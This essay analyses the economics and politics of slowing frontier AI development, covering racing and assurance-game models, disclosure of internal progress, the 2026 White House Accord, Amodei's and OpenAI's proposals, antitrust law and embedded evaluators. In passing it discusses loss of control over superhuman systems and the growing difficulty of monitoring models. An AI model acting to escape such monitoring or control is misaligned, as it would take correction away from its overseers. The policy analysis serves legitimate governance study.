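Bostrom's main objection to delay is that people would die while they waited for cures. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Building it at once would raise life expectancy even if the risk that it killed everyone were almost 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 42 years.

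That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety to improve, the best delay is usually between zero and several years. It is longer if the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

The case for delay depends heavily on the starting risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 5 million people die each month, or 0.06 per cent of the world's population. If AI could have prevented all of those deaths, a month's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.06 percentage points. In the example with a cumulative hazard of 1.0 ahead, a month's pause lowers that probability by 2.4 points, about 40 times the threshold. If the total risk ahead were only 1 per cent, a month of safety research would lower it by about 0.08 points, and the expected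 numbers of lives saved and lost would be nearly equal. People who disagree about delay may therefore care equally about cures and disagree only about how large the risk is.

Bostrom's models also overstate the harm of short delays. They assume that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but is about three times the actual annual death rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today, and according to a note in the online version, other important factors would matter for choosing the best timeline overall. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

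Even people who care only about those now alive needn't accept very large risks for the sake of wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept for AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The limit is about 35 per cent if extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer. Under a common assumption that it loses value faster, the limit is only 4.9 per cent, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halved the death rate, the 4.9 per cent limit would rise to 29 per cent, because longer lives can make up directly for the lives at risk, while extra money matters less as people get richer.

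Jones leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer, though he notes that it might be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds pauses to the analysis, and code that he corrected in August 2025 shows that some pauses are worthwhile. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harm. According to Jones, they found that delay can be best when the harm is partly irreversible. A society that waits can still adopt AI later, but it may be unable to undo a loss of control.

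Delay has drawbacks even if nobody dies because of it. In the strictest plan that Gan considers, labs spend a year on safety alone and then use all their spare computing power for more safety work. Customers get no service until the takeoff period ends in month 30, and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. AI might also reduce other dangers, which would continue during a delay. Binder weighs these background dangers against the risk of AI and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, so the executives who choose the pace may prefer to move faster than would be best for everyone.

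### Slower training and slower release

An opinion column in Observer proposes to avoid most of these drawbacks by slowing only the release of new models. Investment in chips and research would continue, but independent evaluators would test each model before the public could use it, much as regulators require tests of new drugs. Slowing release reduces different dangers than slowing training does.

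| Danger | Effect of slower training | Effect of slower release |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty products | New faults arrive later | Developers have longer to find faults before customers do |
| Misuse by customers | New abilities arrive later | Customers get new abilities later |
| Misuse by thieves | The system they would steal arrives later | Little, because the system already exists |
| Accidents during training and testing | Fewer steps to stronger systems each year | None directly |
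| AI that speeds up its own development | The process slows down | None, if staff can still use the system |

In Gan's terms, a later release reduces the part of state hazard that comes from customers' use. Step hazard continues because the developer is still training stronger systems. The comparison with drugs fails here because an untested compound stays in the laboratory unless someone takes it out, and chemists can't use it to invent the next drug faster. A later release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

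Release delays still have advantages. A developer can end a delay immediately if the tests go well, and customers can keep using older models in the meantime. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on this kind of delay. But during the pause the developer would hold a finished, highly capable system, and state hazard may be highest then. The plan is safe only if the developer can contain the system and protect it from theft.

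The best length for such a delay depends on what the tests show. In one of Bostrom's models, a developer doesn't know whether its system's risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or somewhere in between. It runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, a developer that releases earlier when its system passes and later when it fails does better than one that fixes the date in advance.

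### What slower development would leave in place

If development slowed, criminals could still misuse existing systems and would have more time to learn how. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A rule that limited only the most advanced models would also let open models keep improving. Open models have recently trailed the best closed models by four months, so they could soon match today's best. Defenders would gain time too, for example to repair software before stronger models could attack it. Whether misuse became more or less dangerous would depend on who used the time better. Bostrom argues that any wait just before AGI should be short, partly because systems at that stage could bring dangers such as new bioweapons, swarms of armed drones and even a major war.

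Slower development would not spread power more widely, and some ways of slowing down could concentrate it. If companies held back their best models for six months, their staff would be working with systems half a year ahead of anything customers or outside critics could use. A company could use that advantage in business or politics without selling the model. Limits that only the largest companies can afford to meet would also protect them from newcomers. A government that decided who could train strong models would also gain power, and might give permission to the companies most useful to it.

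A developer with no rivals would have less reason to rush, but it could still make serious mistakes. Customers could not move to a competitor if they found a fault, and researchers would have no other company's results to compare with the developer's own. Managers could also hide a problem more easily if nobody outside the company knew enough to find it. The Soviet nuclear industry had no commercial rivals, and its designers learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods into one type of reactor could briefly raise its power. They had more than two years to correct the fault and warn operators properly before it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986.

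## When rivals can slow down together

The racing argument's fourth premise is that no developer can slow down alone without losing ground. Even if that is true, two developers might slow down together. But in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, only outside enforcement would keep them both slow. Critics of the racing argument object that rivals who share a danger may be playing a different game, in which neither wants to go fast if the other holds back.

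### The assurance game

In an assurance game, each party prefers to go slowly if the other does, and to go fast if the other goes fast. Each is therefore willing to go slowly if it has some assurance that its rival will too.

Developers A and B from the first example share a market worth 10. Each gets 5 if both are careful or both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Suppose now that each fast developer has a separate 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the whole market, instead of causing accident losses of a fixed size as before. The expected results, with A's first, are as follows.

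| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| **A is fast** | 4.8, 1.2 | 1.8, 1.8 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 4.8 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1.2 by being careful and 1.8 by being fast. Being fast is better in that case because B may destroy the market whatever A does, and if the market survives, B will take most of it from a careful A. So there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both are fast.

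The size of the danger determines which game the developers are in. If each fast developer's chance of causing a disaster is below 37.5 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 37.5 and 60 per cent they are in an assurance game, and above 60 per cent each does best to be careful whatever the other does. The middle range exists because a disaster can destroy the market only once, so A's caution protects less when B is already reckless. In the first example, the losses are fixed and add up, so raising them far enough would make caution the best choice whatever the other developer does, with no assurance game in between.

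If the danger is 40 per cent, A should be careful only if it thinks B is at least 75 per cent likely to be careful too. If the danger is 50 per cent, A should be careful even if it thinks B is only 20 per cent likely to be. A greater shared danger can therefore make up for a lack of trust.

Some company heads talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit either game, since developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. We could tell the games apart only after the others had paused, because a developer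 in a prisoner's dilemma would then start again.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the table, each developer chooses only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's.

Meanwhile a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

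Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always develops at maximum speed. What a pacing firm does depends on its position:

- If the firms are level and below the threshold, both go at full speed until they reach it.
- If they are level and on the threshold, both advance exactly as fast as it rises.
- If they are level and a little above it, both pause until it catches up.
- If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it draws level. The leader may press on for a while, but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up.

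The table uses an invented example to show when each strategy can last. In the example, a month of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 4 per cent and lowers its rival's by 3 per cent. The threshold rises half as fast as a firm can develop, and firms discount future profits by 1.5 per cent a month. The hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. A pattern "can last" if neither firm would gain by departing from it.

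| Hazard above the threshold | Both firms race | Both firms pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% a month | Can last | Can't last |
| From 0.5% to 2% a month | Can last | Can last |
| Above 2% a month | Can't last | Can last |

The lower limit is what the two firms gain if both race instead of both pacing. If both race, each firm's profit grows by 1 per cent a month, which is the 4 per cent it gains from its own progress minus the 3 per cent it loses to its rival's. If both pace, profits grow half as fast. Racing together therefore adds half a percentage point a month, and a hazard smaller than that isn't enough to deter them.

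The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is 2 percentage points a month, or half of the 4 per cent from its own progress. Its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the hazard is above 2 per cent a month, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so the race can't be permanent.

Between the two limits, the firms are in much the same position as A and B in the assurance game. At a hazard of 1 per cent a month, pacing is worth 100 times a firm's initial monthly profit, while racing is worth 67 times. Yet a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The threat of a race can keep both firms pacing if each paces until one of them races, after which both race forever. This requires no government, but nothing in the model ensures that the firms will end up pacing.

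They also have to start early. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing even when the firms could have sustained pacing from a safer position, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long, dangerous period without growth. This counts against plans to race now and coordinate later. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms gain less by running ahead of it.

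The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. It also includes only two firms. A third could pull ahead while they paced, and would make the threat of a renewed race harder to direct at any one firm. The threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can't raise it faster by moving staff into safety research, a move Anthropic made in November. If they could, restraint would probably be worth more to them. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' own profits, and note that firms that cared about the public's losses would find it easier to pace.

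### Hidden progress

Developers use new models internally before they release them, and rivals may not know how good those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by having each firm deploy its systems after a fixed delay and hiding its progress from its rival until then. A firm that speeds up has that long to build a lead before its rival can respond. It keeps the lead because the rival can't exceed the maximum speed.

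In the example, at a hazard of 0.6 per cent a month, pacing can last only if firms deploy their systems within about seven months. At 1 per cent they can take up to 33 months, because there is less to gain from a race that is likely to end in disaster. Above 2 per cent, pacing can last however long deployment takes, and below 0.5 per cent it can't last at all.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, perhaps through the kind of embedded evaluator that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Their model probably understates the harm of secrecy. It treats a system as harmless until the firm deploys it, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

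Armstrong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their model, disaster is often more likely when hostile rivals all know every team's capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain when that finding holds. They write about states developing dangerous military technology. They change one assumption of the older model, in which the team with the highest score is certain to win, by letting luck play a part. They call a race more decisive if a small lead makes victory more likely.

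Learning about a rival then has two effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, public knowledge makes the race safer, because cutting safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning and even close rivals have little reason to cut it.

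In one of their examples, a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster and capability ranges from 0 to 1.44. The two effects then balance when a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Secrecy between rivals is safer if that lead gives a higher chance, and openness is safer if it gives a lower one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and built missiles in a hurry. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. With satellites, openness sped up the race. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority until the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, and the first American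 satellite followed four months later. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

The AI race does not look very decisive now, since the leading model changes every few weeks and a company that falls behind can recover. If so, openness about capabilities should make the race safer. That could change if AI takes over AI research and a small lead starts to grow. The race to build the atomic bomb also became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. Once American and British officials were confident that a bomb would work, they spent far more on it and kept the research secret.

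Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep responding to each other, so they can also use information to see whether a rival is holding back and respond if it isn't. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states each choose their level of safety only once, so they can learn only how close the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may play this different role when agreements are possible.

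Developers who want to slow down together gain most from knowing what their rivals are doing, such as whether one has begun a large training run. Detailed rankings of unreleased models could do more harm if winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a measure of a rival's progress also shows how close the race is.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

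If rivals slow down when one firm does, that firm could start a slowdown by itself. Gan tests this in his model of three racing labs by holding one lab to a low level of capability research and calculating what the other two would do.

| Restrained lab's computing power for capability research | The other two labs' | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three labs kept to the same limit |
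|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The other labs slow down only slightly. Even when one lab almost stops its capability research, the risk falls only 27 per cent as much as it would if all three labs kept to the same limit.

The other two slow down because each now has a better chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a disaster. But their contest with each other is also closer than before, which gives them a reason to speed up. In Gan's formula, which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize compared with what each lab keeps even if it loses. If the prize were smaller than he assumes, a little restraint by one lab would make the others go faster.

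One firm's restraint achieves far more in *Racing to Ruin*. In that model, the danger comes only from developing the technology, and a firm that stops can't start again. Once the hazard is high enough compared with the profit from going further, a firm that sees its rival stop does best to stop too. Each firm knows this, so either can end the race by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh say the same holds for more than two firms, as long as each can immediately see the others stop.

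The difference is largely due to what rivals can do in each model. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it can't offer to slow down if the others do too. Real developers can make such offers and change their plans within weeks. But they can also break a promise to stop, which the firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't do.

Gan's result supports a limited form of the fourth premise. A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk, but only by a fraction of what it would fall if its rivals slowed down too, and it gives up much of its chance at the prize.

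### Whether talk of a race creates one

If both racing and restraint can last, which one developers end up with depends on what they expect of one another. This is the best argument for critics of the word "race". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it breeds mistrust and makes it harder for rivals to discuss shared risks. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good.

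Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen between states. When one country invests more in AI because it believes it is in a race, the other takes this as a sign of hostile intent and does the same. Each round of spending then looks like proof that the race is real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another. Arbel and Tokson add that the idea of a race gives companies an excuse to neglect safety and makes it easy to overlook options such as joint safety standards and a slower pace, which make no sense if all that matters is who finishes first.

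They don't test how much effect the talk has. They quote officials who use the idea of a race to argue against regulation, but those officials might oppose regulation anyway. But mistaken beliefs about a rival can drive a race, as they did with missiles in the 1950s. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

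Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the criticism applies when the hazard is in the middle range. A developer that constantly hears that its rivals will never slow down then has good reason to race, and different expectations could change the outcome. If the hazard is low, firms race whatever they say about each other, because they do better by racing even when both could agree to stop.

Askell and colleagues (2019) took a more practical approach and asked what makes cooperation between developers likelier. They named five factors, one of which is trust that the other side will cooperate. The other four correspond to the four results that a developer can get in the assurance game:

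- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (5 in the example).
- **Low exposure:** a careful developer loses little if its rival goes fast (it gets 1.2).
- **Low advantage:** a fast developer gains little from a rival's caution (it gets 4.8).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both go fast (1.8).

Changing any one of these results by 0.4 in the helpful direction lowers the confidence A needs in B from 75 to 50 per cent. So developers who don't trust each other can still make cooperation more likely by changing what each stands to gain or lose. For example, joint safety research would add to the shared upside, and customers who refused to buy from a reckless developer would reduce its advantage. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting false beliefs about whether cooperation is possible, and opening more of AI development to oversight.

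A leader can also reward a rival for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, because a country that broke it would lose what the other shares. But when the reward for being ahead is high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

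### Detection and trust

The usual objection is that coordination works in theory but fails when rivals can't check on each other. *Racing to Ruin* supports part of this objection. If one firm stops first and its rival takes a long time to notice, the firm that stopped remains exposed to the rival's progress and to the danger during the delay. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster, even though they would have stopped if each could have seen the other stop.

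Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops developing. In their numerical example, if we count time in years, a firm that keeps developing faces about a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. Suppose a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

| Chance, in each firm's view, that its rival is willing to stop | Result |
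|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Willing firms race until disaster |
| From about 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Willing firms become less and less likely to race for ever as trust grows |

These levels of trust are low because the danger is so high, and a smaller danger would require more trust. Even in this example, monitoring can't fully replace trust. If a firm sees less than about a 5 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, it races however quickly it would learn what the rival was doing.

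Faster detection can do harm. Suppose that each firm puts the chance at about 8 per cent. If each firm needs more than about 2.3 years to find out whether the other has stopped, the two can agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm is tempted to carry on until it sees that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore achieve nothing, or make matters worse, where a large one would succeed.

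### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Monitoring helps even less when rivals disagree about the danger. Suppose that in the assurance game A puts each fast developer's chance of causing a disaster at 40 per cent, while B puts it at 20 per cent. B then expects 6.4 from going fast alone, more than the 5 it would get if both were careful. If A goes fast, B expects 3.2 from going fast too and only 1.6 from being careful. So B goes fast whatever A does. A can predict this, so even perfect monitoring would only confirm what it already expects. A goes fast too, because it expects 1.8 from doing so and 1.2 from being careful.

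Something similar happens when rivals agree on how likely a disaster is but differ in how much they mind it. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. In their model, this makes a democracy take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

Rivals may also disagree about how bad it would be to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that either pause or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It separates the harm of falling under a rival's power from the harm of an uncontrolled superintelligence. A government that thinks the two equally bad has little reason to pause, while one that fears loss of control much more may want a moratorium out of self-interest.

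Estimates of the danger from AI differ even more widely than A's and B's, from 5 per cent in some surveys of researchers to the 75 per cent that Gan's main scenario assumes for a full-speed takeoff. A developer whose estimate is near 5 per cent could in good faith decline to join a voluntary slowdown that a developer whose estimate is near 75 per cent thinks essential.

Even with its lower estimate of the danger, B would gain from a rule that bound both developers, though it would break a voluntary agreement. It expects 5 if both are careful and 3.2 if both are fast. B would no longer gain from the rule if it thought the danger negligible, or if fast development made the whole market grow enough to outweigh the risk.

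## Agreements and laws to slow development

In 2026, American politicians, companies and company employees proposed several ways to restrain all the leading AI developers at once. Half a century earlier, biologists had jointly paused some of their research without a law requiring it.

### The pauses of 1974 and 2023

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which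 paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly, but no leading developer paused and no government imposed one.

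Berg and his colleagues worked in the field themselves, and they asked a small number of scientists to put off a few types of experiment until a meeting some months away. Hardly anyone had a product to sell. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, opened only in 1976. The biologists also knew what precautions they could take, such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. Most people who signed the 2023 letter did not work at the companies that would have had to stop. Those companies had customers, investors and close rivals, and no funding agency could make them comply.

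### From the employees' statement to the White House Accord

In July 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but it does not ask for a slowdown and binds nobody. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge can matter in an assurance game, because each developer holds back only if it expects the others to.

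On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

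In September Amodei proposed three steps for slowing down. First, companies would let embedded evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits with their governments' help. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the second step as a series of checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could take it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

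On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's. The signatories left legislation for later, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump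 and Industry Leaders*).

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still do as much capability research as it likes and gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. In his example, if each of the three labs raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower it to 4 per cent.

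Part of the difference arises because safer labs go faster in the model, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power and leaving none for customers. No real company could afford that, so Gan's figures probably overstate how much of the benefit of audits the race would cancel. His main point doesn't depend on them, since the accord doesn't limit speed. Freedom Bunker notes that Google, a signatory, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have planned these releases before it signed, but the accord gave it no reason to delay them.

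The United States and China had taken a smaller step a few days earlier. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Amodei welcomed the channel, which could help if an AI system caused damage across borders or one government mistook an accident for an attack. But neither government announced a limit on its own developers, so there is no limit yet for the other to verify or enforce.

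### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November both Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published proposals for common limits. Amodei's is an outline for a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
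4. A much more capable new model could not help to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable danger to the public. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm.

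The waiting period limits how quickly AI can speed up its own development. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations of models a year could help build their successors, however good AI became at research. A 60-day wait would allow six generations, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow 26. Staff could still use older models for capability research during the wait, so the rule would mainly limit how much progress accelerates.

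The resulting delay would be modest, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

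Lifland's model also gives rough estimates of how much Anthropic's own measures could slow development. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period, the same two milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later, respectively. Its six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research would continue. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

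OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Under OpenAI's plan, the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

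To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the pieces of a text that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, although rivals could learn from the figures. A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. If the probability improves to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea of publishing these figures to an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki called for shared measures of progress.

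Perplexity has drawbacks as a legal limit. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have seen it in training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could fail to cover the kind of progress developers now rely on most. Perplexity is also easier to use for ranking models against one another than for measuring how far they are ahead of people.

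| Text (2026) | Who must comply | What it requires | Who checks | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | Asks for tools to slow down with | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies that volunteered | Four layers of safety controls, no limit on speed | The company's own team and board, and an outside auditor | No penalty |
| Amodei's outline, November | All American frontier developers, if Congress passes it | Testing, safety thresholds and a 60- to 90-day wait | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block the model |
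| OpenAI's proposal, November | Nobody yet | Limits on capability and safeguards at each threshold | Not decided | Not decided |

### Antitrust law

The leading companies could slow development most directly by agreeing to do so, but American antitrust law may forbid this. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction of output, like an agreement among carmakers to build fewer cars. Courts condemn such a restriction without weighing its benefits if it stands alone. If it is part of a legitimate joint project, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

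A safety argument may not help much in defending an agreement to slow AI development against an antitrust challenge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, saying that cheap bids would lead to dangerous construction. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and the engineers could not justify restraining it by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

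Such an agreement could also hurt customers. OpenAI cut its price by seven eighths between o3 and GPT-5, and companies that had agreed to hold back better models would have less reason to make such cuts. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because obeying a law is not an agreement between competitors. Companies can also legally lobby together for such a law. Short of legislation, the government could mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions, as Amodei has suggested. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection by requiring courts to judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason.

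Companies can take some measures without an agreement, such as each deciding independently to admit evaluators or publish its progress. Holland & Knight adds that a court would view companies more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables. The accord provides for something similar, and legal caution may be one reason it contains nothing on speed. Even so, a law firm that Gan cites says the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

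### Checking that a company has slowed down

Outsiders can hardly tell whether Anthropic has delayed its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic's October prospectus is some evidence for the delay, because it had already disclosed that the company had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic's 14-day rule is harder to check, because safety work is exempt and the company decides which work counts as safety. Research on how models reason, for instance, could serve both safety and the work that the rule restricts.

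Gan notes that a lab would improve its odds of winning by secretly breaking a common rule, even if every other lab obeyed it. A law therefore has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by ignoring the waiting period and had a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the company. If inspectors raised the chance to 80 per cent, the fine would only have to exceed $2.5 billion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

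Embedded evaluators could make cheating easier to detect, but the media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would be independent enough. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He thinks AI evaluators would either depend on the industry for their pay or earn far less than the people they watch and be tempted to apply for jobs at the same companies. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's false accounts while earning large fees from it.

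A law could answer much of this objection by making evaluators public employees, giving them the right to see everything, and barring them for some years from joining the companies they inspect. Amodei's outline would make access mandatory for every frontier developer. But thezvi thinks a company could comply with a mandatory reporting rule without revealing much, and says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it actually follows.

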